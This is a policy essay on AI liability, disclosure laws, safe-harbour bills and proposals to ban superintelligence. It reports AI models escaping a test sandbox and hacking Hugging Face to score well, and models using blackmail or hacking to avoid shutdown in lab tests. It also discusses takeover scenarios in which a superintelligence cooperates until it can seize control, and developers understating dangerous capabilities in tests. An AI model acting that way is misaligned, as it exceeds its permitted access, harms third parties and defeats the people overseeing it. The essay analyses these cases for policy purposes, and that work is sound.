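In his 2014 book *Permissionless Innovation*, the technology policy analyst Adam Thierer argues that people should be free to try new technologies without first asking the government. He says anyone who gets hurt can rely on existing contract, fraud and tort law.

On this view, courts have an advantage over legislatures because they act on proven harm. The judge in the pharmacy case has to decide what one chatbot told one customer and whether a company was careless, while a legislator writing a licensing rule has to guess how millions of people will use models that don't exist yet. If the guess is wrong, the rule burdens every developer until the legislature changes it. A mistaken verdict mainly affects the parties, and judges can often avoid repeating it. Judges have already adapted rules about barges to cars and medicines, so supporters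 expect them to do the same for AI.

Rinehart (2024) adds in *The Four Fault Lines in AI Policy* that precaution has an opportunity cost. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that caution can be valuable because it keeps future choices open. Twenty years later, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck pointed out that society also loses whatever it would have gained by acting sooner.

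Suppose a new diagnostic model would save 1,000 lives a year but has a 1% chance of a hidden flaw that would kill 50,000 people. Delaying its release for a year of testing that was sure to find the flaw would prevent 500 expected deaths, but the model would not save 1,000 people that year. If the chance of a flaw were 3%, the same testing would prevent 1,500 expected deaths and be worth the delay. The argument therefore still depends on a forecast of how likely the flaw is. Rinehart would accept "even large existential risks" if advanced AI reduced mortality.

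Dean Ball, who proposed transparency measures with Kokotajlo, objects to rules that would let officials stop a release. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers to submit advanced systems to the Energy Department for testing and approval. A company that deployed a system without complying would be fined $1 million a day. Ball called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI", according to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI*. Disclosure delays a product much less than required approval would, since a developer can often publish the results of tests it already runs.

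Reason, a libertarian magazine, also opposes the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products. It points out that the harms in the bill include emotional distress and some distortions of a person's behaviour. These are harder to measure than a broken arm, and when a chatbot causes them through words, the First Amendment may limit what courts can do. The magazine argues that companies would spend time and money "bubble-wrapping" their tools instead of keeping the United States ahead in AI.

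Opponents also dislike strict liability because it could make developers pay damages for crimes their customers commit. A developer could reduce that cost by refusing more requests, but many of the refused requests would be legitimate.

The weakness of relying on courts is that they adapt the law only when they decide cases. *Garcia*, the suit over a Character.AI chatbot, ended in a settlement, so companies still don't know for certain whether a chatbot is a product.

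### The Trump administration's preference for liability

On 15 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee that the best guarantee of safety was for AI's creators to be liable for what they build. He urged Congress not to give AI labs "a blank check on liability", according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. He repeated the point on television six days later. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that Bessent accused the labs of warning about extinction while asking for a "liability shield", and said they could slow down whenever they wanted.

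Bessent's charge fits some companies better than others. Days before his testimony, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development and asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". That sounds like relief from competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals, rather than immunity from injured people's claims. OpenAI, however, had supported an Illinois bill to limit liability for catastrophes.

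The administration treats liability as a reason not to regulate. President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "strong and smart" president, and that the government already had "tremendous" regulatory and criminal power over AI companies. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reports that Trump also planned to appoint an AI czar and a task force. Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department had no plans to regulate AI but would investigate anyone who broke criminal law.

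Other parts of the administration's policy could weaken liability. FBI Director Kash Patel suggested that the bureau would focus on people who create models to commit crimes, which would exclude accidents during testing. In March, the White House had urged Congress to override state AI laws, and most liability law is state law.

### Whether existing law covers an autonomous agent

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with some safeguards turned down. The models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information that would help them with the test. They took about 17,000 actions in under two days. Anthropic, Meta and Google later disclosed that their own models had broken into other organisations' systems.

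Many lawyers doubt that the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers such cases. It punishes people who knowingly or intentionally access a computer without authorisation, and nobody at OpenAI told the models to do so. Leonard Bailey, who once led the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, would not bring a charge under the current law, according to *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026). Kiran Raj, another former Justice Department official, told Tucker that even if an agent acts intentionally, it would be hard to attribute its intention to the company.

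Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer Johnson interviewed, thinks repeated incidents weaken this defence because only the first company could claim not to know what its models might do. Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) suggests that a clause of the act with a recklessness standard might also apply to a company that disabled safeguards while leaving a model some connection to the outside world. But under that clause recklessness concerns the damage, and the defendant must still have accessed the computer intentionally.

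There is little case law to help. On 5 August an appeals court ruled that Amazon was unlikely to succeed in claiming that the AI company Perplexity's agents violated the hacking law by entering customers' accounts. The Indian Express' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* notes that those agents were working for human users, so the ruling does not decide what happens when a model acts alone.

Tort law has a similar gap. An employer generally pays for wrongs that employees commit while doing their jobs, even if it hired and supervised them carefully. Weil gives the example of a nightclub bouncer in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?* The club is liable if he is too rough while working the door and breaks a customer's arm, but not if he leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. OpenAI's models were pursuing a goal OpenAI had set, a high test score, so they resemble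 the bouncer working the door.

But an AI model is not an employee or a legal person, so Hugging Face would have to prove that people at OpenAI were careless. Testing a model with fewer safeguards may have been reasonable given what they knew. Product liability would also be a poor fit, at least for the one unreleased model involved.

Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared the developer to a tiger owner who doesn't lock the cage, which would make the developer responsible for failing to take an obvious precaution. Weil wants frontier developers to face rules like those for keepers of wild animals, who traditionally have to pay for harm the animals cause even if the cage was securely locked.

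Case law may still adapt, as Thierer would expect. The law professor Ryan Calo argues in The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* that OpenAI could point to the lack of precedent but later defendants could not, because the danger is now foreseeable. This would help later victims more than the first one. Case law also adapts only if somebody sues, and Hugging Face's chief executive said he had no plans to. But Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that by the end of September OpenAI did face a lawsuit over its agents' attacks.

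### Disclosure in exchange for a safe harbour

A developer can't know in advance what a jury will consider reasonable care in training a model, and a safe harbour would reduce this uncertainty. Ball proposed one in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Private bodies under government oversight would certify developers that volunteered, and certified developers would be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse of models.

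The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, which the Republican senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, offers a narrower exchange. It would protect a developer from liability when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses its AI system in work for a client, unless the developer was reckless. In return, the developer would have to publish a model card and the system's design specifications, and explain the system's limits to the professionals who use it.

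If a pharmacist had consulted the model and passed on its bad advice, the RISE Act could protect the developer and leave the pharmacist responsible. The Act would not cover a chatbot that advises customers directly. Protecting developers in exchange for documentation makes some sense where a trained person can read the documentation and check an answer before anyone relies on it, but less if the documentation is too general to show when the system is likely to be wrong.

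### Illinois's SB 3444

State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444 in the Illinois General Assembly in February 2026. The bill, titled the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations or at a computing cost above $100 million. It has no revenue threshold.

The shield applies only to "critical harm", which means death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. A frontier model must have caused the harm or materially enabled it, in one of two ways:

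- someone created or used a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- the model acted without meaningful human intervention, in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

A developer would be liable for such harm only if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. To qualify for this protection, it would have to publish a safety and security protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a transparency report at release. These conditions would not apply if the developer didn't reasonably foresee a material difference in capabilities or risks between the new model and one it had already evaluated in a similar way. An ordinary update might therefore need no new documents.

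The protocol need only give a "high-level summary" of seven subjects, including tests, risk thresholds, safeguards and cybersecurity. The transparency report must name the model, summarise the test results and describe how the developer responded to any risks. The developer may redact trade secrets and proprietary information from both documents without the explanation that California's SB 53 requires.

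A developer that has produced a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the EU's requirements for general-purpose models, or by agreeing to let a federal agency examine its models and publish information about the evaluations of released ones. It would have to certify a federal agreement to the state's Attorney General. A materially false certification would violate the act, but the text sets no penalty for one.

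The final section of the Illinois act would end the act if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements. It would also treat compliance with another state's substantially similar framework as compliance with the act. A large developer might therefore get immunity in Illinois by making disclosures that California already requires.

OpenAI supported the bill. Caitlin Niedermeyer, of its Global Affairs team, testified that a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" could create friction without making AI much safer, as PPC Land (2026) reports. She thought state laws could help if they led towards a federal system. Another OpenAI spokesperson said the bill's approach would reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology.

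Anthropic opposed it. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) quotes a company official who called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Anthropic instead supported SB 3261, which combined safety plans and incident reports with liability for serious harm to children. The law professor Anat Lior told Munis that companies are typically liable for highly dangerous activities regardless of fault, so requiring proof of intent or recklessness sets "the bar very low" for developers.

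Scott Wisor, of the advocacy group Secure AI Project, said that 90% of people in an Illinois poll opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The question, as he described it, did not mention the disclosures companies would make in return, so the figure may overstate opposition to the bill. Cunningham himself said in April that the final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief. The Senate extended the committee deadline three times, then returned the bill to its Assignments Committee on 22 May without a recorded vote, according to the legislative record in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

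Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which gives developers no such shield.

### The same catastrophe with and without the shield

Suppose a medical supplier uses an AI agent to arrange deliveries. The agent can't get the information it needs, so it breaks into a hospital group's network, though no one told it to. It disables equipment there, and 120 patients die. A court values each death at $5 million and finds $300 million of property damage, for a total of $900 million.

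The developer had seen similar break-ins during testing. It judged the risk small and released the agent without a monitoring system that a careful company would have used. It had published its protocol and transparency report, and it had followed the protocol before release.

Under negligence law, the families and the hospitals could win $900 million if they proved that the missing monitoring system caused the harm. With the SB 3444 shield, they would also have to prove that the developer was reckless. The developer would reply that it had considered the risk and honestly thought it was small.

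The table shows what the developer would owe after different findings, assuming it has enough money and strict liability does not apply.

| What the court finds | Without the shield | With the shield |
|---|---|---|
| The developer took reasonable care | $0 | $0 |
| It was careless, but published its documents and followed its protocol | $900 million | $0 |
| It was careless and did not follow its protocol before release | $900 million | $900 million |
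| It was reckless | $900 million | $900 million |

The shield changes the result only for a careless developer that met the conditions. SB 3444 protects only developers, so the victims could still sue the medical supplier, but they would have to show that the supplier was at fault.

The threshold also means that a careless developer could owe less when more people die. If 99 patients had died and nobody else had been seriously injured, the shield would not apply, and the developer would owe $795 million. With one more death, the loss would rise to $800 million, but the shield would apply and the developer would owe nothing.

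### California's SB 813

California considered a broader shield in SB 813. The version described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) would have let the Attorney General designate private organisations to certify AI models and applications. Certification would have been a complete defence to claims for personal injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. Deployers could also have used the defence, and recklessness would not have ruled it out.

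The committee's analysis gives the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but puts the vehicles on the road anyway. If one of them killed a pedestrian, the family could not recover damages from the company or the software's developer. The analysis also warns that certifiers competing for customers might lower their standards, and that certified companies would have little financial reason to do more than the minimum.

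Supporters, including a group of academics and civil society experts, argued that independent specialists could update safety standards faster than a government agency. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier. Consumer lawyers opposed the immunity, while technology trade groups objected that the criteria were vague and that industry was excluded from the certifying bodies.

In April 2025 the author agreed to replace the complete defence with a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken due care. A victim could overcome it with contrary evidence. Plaintiffs in negligence cases must already prove a lack of care, so the presumption would have given developers much less protection than the complete defence.

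By June 2026 the bill had changed again. *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a version that provided no immunity and created a state commission to write auditing standards. AI safety groups now supported the bill, and technology trade associations still opposed it. Amendments in August removed the commission.

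Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version of SB 813 on 9 September 2026. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must set criteria for independent verification organisations by January 2028, but no developer has to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued a year earlier that courts could already consider such evidence.

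Even this clause worried the Business Software Alliance (2026), a software trade group whose members include OpenAI. It wrote that companies might feel obliged to buy supposedly voluntary audits in case they were sued. It asked the legislature to bar plaintiffs from using the lack of an audit to prove negligence, but the final text contains no such protection.

| | SB 3444 | RISE Act | SB 813, first draft | SB 813, as signed |
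|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains protection | Frontier developers | Developers whose AI professionals use | Developers, deployers and users | Nobody automatically |
| What the company must do | Publish a protocol and report; follow the protocol before release | Publish a model card and specifications; inform professionals | Use a certified model or application | Nothing; audits are voluntary |
| Harm covered | Mass casualties or $1 billion in damage | Errors in professional services | Personal injury and property damage | Any harm from AI |
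| Effect on a lawsuit | Immunity unless intentional or reckless | Immunity unless reckless or worse | Immunity unless intentional | The court may consider an audit |

### The case for the bargain and the case against it

The bargain could give companies a strong reason to keep their promises. Under SB 53, a developer that breaks its own safety framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. In the hospital example, a careless developer that broke its protocol before release would lose the shield and owe $900 million.

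A safe harbour also protects careful companies from mistaken verdicts. Jurors who have just heard that 120 people died may find it hard to judge what looked reasonable beforehand. If a careful developer still had a 20% chance of losing such a case, its expected cost would be $180 million, and it might withhold a useful product to avoid that.

Both benefits depend on demanding conditions. SB 3444 would let a company write its own protocol, so the company could most easily keep its liability shield by promising very little. The company's duty to follow the protocol would cover only the period before release, although the bill calls for a description of how the company will monitor a model afterwards. Weil told Munis that the requirement was very weak in exchange for "near total protection" from liability for extreme events. A certifier could set stricter conditions, but only if companies couldn't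 choose a more lenient one.

People who want both measures have another reason to refuse the exchange, because they want victims to be able to use what companies disclose. In the hospital example, the families might use the developer's transparency report to show that the developer knew about the break-ins. Under SB 3444, they would still lose unless that evidence proved recklessness.

The terms also affect the camps differently. SB 3444 would still let the pharmacy's customer sue, because her injury is far too small to count as critical harm, but it would remove the financial threat that people who fear catastrophe want developers to face. SB 813's first draft would also have blocked her claim if the chatbot had been certified. A free-market supporter could accept either bill in exchange for a disclosure rule, while people in the other two camps would give up a remedy they already have.

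## Why some say both measures fall short of preventing extinction

Some people who fear that AI could cause human extinction think disclosure and liability would be too weak even if companies got no shield in return. They want governments to halt the most advanced AI development, or at least require a licence for it. MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, called for an international halt in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The campaign groups ControlAI and PauseAI also want to stop companies from building superintelligence.

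A person can want a halt and still support both measures. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) call it "extremely unsafe" for companies to develop AI with little government intervention, but they list reporting requirements among the steps that could prepare governments for a halt. On liability, they note that some people expect existing law to be a key part of AI governance, and they ask about the pros and cons of such approaches. They write for MIRI's Technical Governance Team rather than for MIRI as a whole.

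Five arguments support the view that disclosure and liability are not enough. They rest on different premises, so a reader can accept some and reject others.

### Extinction leaves no plaintiff and no court

Liability influences a company through the payments it expects to make. If AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue. If people survived but had permanently lost control to AI, courts might still exist but could hardly enforce their judgments.

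The argument also assumes that AI could cause human extinction. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues from ControlAI and the AI company Conjecture, sets out the reasoning of those who think it could. They argue that a superintelligence could outmanoeuvre any human attempt to control it, so switching one on with the wrong goals would be irreversible. Because almost any goal requires energy and computing equipment, they expect that the system would eventually take resources that people need to live. Estimates of the danger vary widely. Yudkowsky puts the risk of extinction above 95%, Anthropic's Dario Amodei has said 10–25% (including deliberate misuse), and the AI researcher Yann LeCun has said zero.

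Suppose a new model has a 1% chance of causing an accident that costs other people $2 billion, and a 0.1% chance of causing extinction. The developer's expected liability is $20 million for the accident and nothing for extinction, however strict the law is. Liability therefore gives the developer no reason to buy a $30 million safeguard that prevents only extinction. Its managers presumably want to live, but how strongly that motivates them depends on how dangerous they think the model is.

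Supporters of liability can reply that smaller accidents may come before one that causes extinction, and that the same safeguards may prevent both. If better containment cost $15 million and removed both risks, the developer would buy it to avoid the $20 million. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was one such smaller accident. Having to pay for the damage would give OpenAI a reason to improve its containment, which would also help with a more dangerous model.

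This reply fails if the most dangerous systems don't cause small accidents. Amadori and colleagues include a scenario in which a superintelligence cooperates until it can take over. Courts would have nothing to punish before then. (A disaster that people survive but no company could pay for raises a separate economic problem.)

### Disclosure reveals a danger but does not remove it

SB 53 lets a developer publish alarming test results and release the model anyway, if the company's own framework allows the release. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the bill's approach "very light-touch". The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation opposes using the bill as a national model. Its *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quotes the statement "Transparency alone is insufficient" from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*,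 on which the bill was based.

This argument assumes that nobody who reads the disclosure will have both the power and the will to stop the company, and that the company's engineers can't simply repair the fault once they know about it. Barnett and Scher think researchers don't know, even in principle, how to properly inspect the motives of advanced models. Learning to shape those motives reliably may take decades. A developer can therefore report how a model behaved in tests, but it doesn't know whether the model would behave the same way with far more power.

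People who favour disclosure can reply that it gives others a reason to act. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders justified his bill by citing incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had entered other organisations' systems. He announced the bill on 3 September 2026, a few weeks after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. His case would have been much weaker if the public had not known about these incidents.

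But the incidents led to a bill that Congress has not passed. Whether weak laws tend to lead to strong ones is a broader question. The example also depends on the public learning about the incidents, whereas the three state laws keep incident reports confidential. A danger reported only to a state office would lead to stronger action only if officials acted on it themselves or told someone who could.

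### The decisive harm may come from a model that nobody has released

Much of the law takes effect when a company releases or sells something. Developers must publish a report with each new model, and product liability mainly concerns products that people can buy or use. A company may meanwhile be using a more capable model internally. The argument assumes that such a model could do irreversible damage from inside the company, in one of two ways:

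- It could escape, for example by copying itself to computers it controls or by blackmailing an engineer into helping it.
- It could do the company's AI research and build successors that nobody understands well enough to control.

Amadori and colleagues cite tests by Anthropic and Palisade Research in which models used hacking or blackmail to avoid being shut down. Those models were too weak to succeed. The Hugging Face attack is better evidence that containment can fail, because the models involved did escape, and at least one of them was unreleased. However, they were trying to do well on a test, which is far from taking over the world.

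Some laws already apply to AI that companies use internally. SB 53's rules on frameworks and confidential risk summaries cover models that a company keeps for itself, and negligence law can apply to an accident during testing. Congress may go further. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting a federal AI bill, the FRONTIER Act. The new version would set disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement, in which AI does most of the work of creating its successors.

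These rules reduce the secrecy around internal models, but they don't give officials a way to stop a model. Under SB 53, a California official who read in a quarterly summary that a model was designing its own successor could not order the company to switch that model off.

### Competition pushes companies on even when they know the risk

Suppose two companies are racing to build a more powerful system. The chance of disaster is 10% if both continue, 8% if one stops, and zero if both stop. A company that stops alone gives up its chance of winning and lowers the danger by only two percentage points. It may sincerely want both to stop and still refuse to stop first.

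The argument assumes that each company expects its rivals to continue and that the winner gains a great deal. If so, better information about the risk changes little because the companies already know about it. Some AI company leaders have made statements that fit this argument. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries had also paused. A month later, Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too.

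This argument is weaker if the law applies to every competitor, because the careful company is at less of a disadvantage when both companies have to pay for the accidents they cause. Disclosure may also help companies check whether their rivals are keeping a promise to slow down. Barnett and Scher themselves list public discussion of safety problems, government inspections and sharing research on threats among the options for reducing a race between companies.

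An American law has much less influence on developers in China than on those at home. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* points out that Chinese companies already build models near the frontier. If only the United States paused, they would catch up with American companies and eventually overtake them, and the danger from uncontrolled AI might be just as great. A national pause has this problem as much as disclosure and liability do, which is why many people who want a halt also want a treaty.

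### Events may move faster than reports and lawsuits

Courts are slow. Fifteen months passed between Sewell Setzer's death and the ruling that let most of his mother's lawsuit proceed. Reports are faster, but OpenAI's models finished their attack on Hugging Face in less than the 72 hours New York allows for filing one.

The argument also depends on the premise that AI could go from manageable to uncontrollable in weeks or months. People who expect this usually think AI will take over AI research. Progress would then no longer depend on how fast human researchers work, and each generation of models would speed up the development of the next. According to Amadori and colleagues, some of them think a superintelligence would quickly surpass the combined intelligence of humanity.

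Progress may be slower than that. Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades of gradual adoption, which would leave time for many accidents, lawsuits and new laws. Some accounts of human extinction also describe a gradual process. In one, governments and companies delegate more and more decisions to AI because they fear falling behind rivals who do so, until they all depend on it too much to switch it off. Reports could track that process over several years. Liability would be less useful, because there might be no single accident to sue over and no single company to blame.

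If progress is sudden, most of the replies to the other arguments fail as well. Smaller accidents would have little time to occur, and courts would not yet have decided the resulting cases. Congress takes months or years to pass a law, so it could not pass one in response to a disclosure in time. A quarterly summary of internal risks could describe a model that the company had already replaced several times.

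Rules that were already working before the acceleration would still have some effect. If earlier lawsuits had made developers invest in containment, it would already be in place. A government that already had the power to shut down a data centre could act on a warning within hours. This is a reason to pass such rules early, and Barnett and Scher give a similar reason for preparing to halt AI development before there is enough support for a halt.

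### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders, an independent, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, introduced it in the House the next day. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence.

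The bill would permanently prohibit anyone from developing or deploying a superintelligence. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, explains that this means any system that could outperform people in most cognitive domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An earlier summary, which Sanders and Casar published in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also covered systems that merely match people "across a broad range of domains or tasks". That wording could have banned models much like those already on sale.

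The bill would also pause development of models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state frontier laws. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that during the pause nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a model, or deploy an unreleased one. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules, so a president or Congress could prolong it by leaving posts empty or unfunded.

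After that, companies would need a charter, in effect a licence, to build or sell advanced AI, and approval before deploying each system. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that the department could inspect models before release and order a company to disconnect, modify or disable one.

The government could dissolve a company that broke the rules, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Decision-makers who acted recklessly could go to prison for up to 20 years. These penalties would apply to building a prohibited system, whether or not it had hurt anyone, so they avoid the problem that no court would exist after extinction. Officials would still have to find out about the system in time.

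The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that several AI company employees endorsed the bill. One of them, Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, speaking for himself and not the company, said that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity".

The bill had little chance in the Republican Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November. Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original House sponsors, then called for a pause, regulation of the industry and a superintelligence ban to top the party's agenda "on day 1". But the bills were still in committee after the election and will lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so sponsors would have to reintroduce them. President Trump could also veto a new version, and Democrats don't have the two-thirds majorities to override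 him. His Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models.

### Licences, a halt and an international agreement

A licence is useful only if the agency that grants it can tell a safe model from a dangerous one. An agency can test whether a model gives instructions for making a biological weapon, but it is much harder to test whether the model will stay obedient when it is far more capable. Barnett and Scher believe current methods cannot reliably do this. They conclude that an international agreement could not currently allow AI progress to continue while excluding misaligned AI, and a national licensing agency would face the same difficulty. People who think researchers will soon develop adequate tests have more reason to prefer licences to a halt.

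Barnett and Scher's main proposal is an "Off Switch", meaning the equipment, laws and institutions that would let governments shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. Countries could build it without agreeing on how likely extinction is, since building it would not commit them to using it. Barnett and Scher think it would also help against terrorists who use AI and in other national security emergencies. They accept that a halt does not yet have enough political support.

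Such a system would rely heavily on controlling computer chips. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, which are harder to hide than software. Governments could monitor where the chips are and what companies do with them, much as inspectors verify compliance with nuclear treaties. They would also have to prevent the theft of model weights and decide in advance how to respond to an emergency. The halt might last for decades, until researchers had good reason to think development could resume safely.

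Barnett and Scher compare this plan with three alternatives. The first is the current light-touch approach. In the second, the US government races to build superintelligence before its rivals. In the third, great powers keep each other's AI weak by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead. The table gives their ratings for four dangers. "Lock-in" means that a harmful political order, such as a worldwide dictatorship, becomes permanent.

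| Approach | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US government project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-touch regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These are judgements rather than measurements, and the first row describes a successful halt. If one country secretly continued, the others might give up their own research and still face the danger. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that a halt would be hard to carry out and would delay the benefits of AI. Officials could also abuse the power to shut down AI projects, although Barnett and Scher think careful design and enforcement by several countries would reduce this risk.

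Sanders also wants an international agreement, and compares the task to the arms control talks between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. Those talks concerned weapons that both governments already had and could count, whereas an AI agreement would have to cover private companies and software whose capabilities even its developer may not know. Still, any agreement that countries could verify would include mutual transparency, so laws that give governments experience inspecting AI companies might be useful preparation.

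### Useful first steps or false assurance

The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter and wants strict liability, also supports more modest laws. In the institute's *Statement on the veto of California bill SB 1047*, Aguirre (2024) called the governor's veto "incredibly disappointing". A year later, in *Michael Kleinman reacts to breakthrough AI safety legislation*, Kleinman (2025) applauded the signing of SB 53, a much weaker law, on the institute's behalf.

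Other organisations combine all of these measures in one programme. Lau and colleagues report that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants companies to be required to report AI incidents, government to have the power to halt catastrophically risky deployments, and Congress to write liability rules for AI. Under this plan, officials could act on an alarming report.

A harsher objection is that weak rules do harm because they make people feel safe. Legislators may believe they have dealt with AI and move on, while the public may take a long safety framework as proof that the company is in control. Companies could encourage this false sense of safety with unreliable tests. Barnett and Scher list several ways a developer might understate a model's dangerous abilities, such as putting little effort into the tests, giving outside evaluators a weaker version, or leaving out important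 results. A reader of the published report might then be less worried than if the company had published nothing.

Barnett and Scher treat this as a reason to find ways to make companies test properly, not as a reason for governments to abandon transparency. ARI's complaint is also narrower, since it concerns the use of SB 53 as a national standard. The false-assurance objection succeeds only if disclosure laws prevent stronger measures that legislators would otherwise have passed. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is some evidence against this, because Sanders introduced it after SB 53 took effect. But one bill still in committee can't show what most legislators would have done without the state laws.

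### The objection that extinction gets too much attention

People who think extinction is very unlikely have the opposite complaint. Amadori and colleagues describe a broad group, some optimistic about the results and some not, who expect AI to take over many human tasks without ending civilisation or overturning the economy. If they are right, courts and plaintiffs will still exist after any AI accident, and there will usually be time to change the law. The five arguments would then give little reason to halt development.

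People who prioritize present harms add that rules about extinction take attention away from people AI is already hurting. DAIR made this criticism of the 2023 pause letter. The state frontier laws give it some support, since they cover only catastrophic risks and do nothing for a job applicant rejected by biased software or for the pharmacy's customer.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would also do little for them. Its pause would apply to new and unreleased models, so the pharmacy could keep using a chatbot already on the market. If the underlying model exceeded the computing threshold, the ban on modifying and fine-tuning might even stop the developer from correcting the advice that injured her, unless the final rules exempted repairs.

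However, the two kinds of law don't have to compete. New York has passed both rules on companion chatbots and the RAISE Act, and California has separate laws on training data and catastrophic risk. The complaint about attention is more serious in Congress, which passes far fewer AI laws than the states do and may have time for only one major bill.

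## Whether disclosure changes what developers do

Some people hope disclosure will give early warning of a dangerous model, while others fear it will only make the public feel safe. Who is right depends on what developers do once they have to publish. The evidence comes from scorecards of AI companies, the first year of SB 53, and industries where disclosure laws are decades old.

### Four steps from a report to safer conduct

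Suppose a law requires a developer to report how it contains its AI agents during tests. The report can make those tests safer if:

- the developer produces the information, which it can do only if it monitors its agents
- the information is true
- someone able to act on it reads it, such as an official, a customer or a journalist
- the developer expects that reader to do something unwelcome, such as sue or ask for a stricter law.

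Improving a weak step helps more than improving a strong one. Suppose, for illustration, that the steps succeed with probabilities of 90%, 80%, 50% and 50%, each assuming that the earlier ones did. The report then changes the tests in 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 18% of cases. Making sure that every developer produced the information would raise this to only 20%, but making sure that the right person read it would raise it to 36%.

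Disclosure may also lead a developer to improve even if no outsider reads the report, because engineers who have to measure a danger may notice a fault and fix it. Outsiders can rarely tell whether this has happened.

### How much developers publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether a company discloses the computing power it used to train its main model. The average score was about 41, compared with 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

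The fall since 2024 looks worse than it was. Only nine indicators stayed the same, and the researchers made several of the others stricter. They also added companies, and only seven companies submitted their own reports, down from 14 the year before. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* also mentions the change in criteria. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

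The earlier rise is better evidence that outside attention works. In 2024 the researchers asked companies to fill in reports themselves, and each company disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Some companies set up internal procedures to do this. But the effect did not last. Reporting was voluntary, and in 2025 most of the 23 companies the researchers contacted did not submit a report.

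Voluntary promises to publish safety frameworks show a similar pattern. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025.

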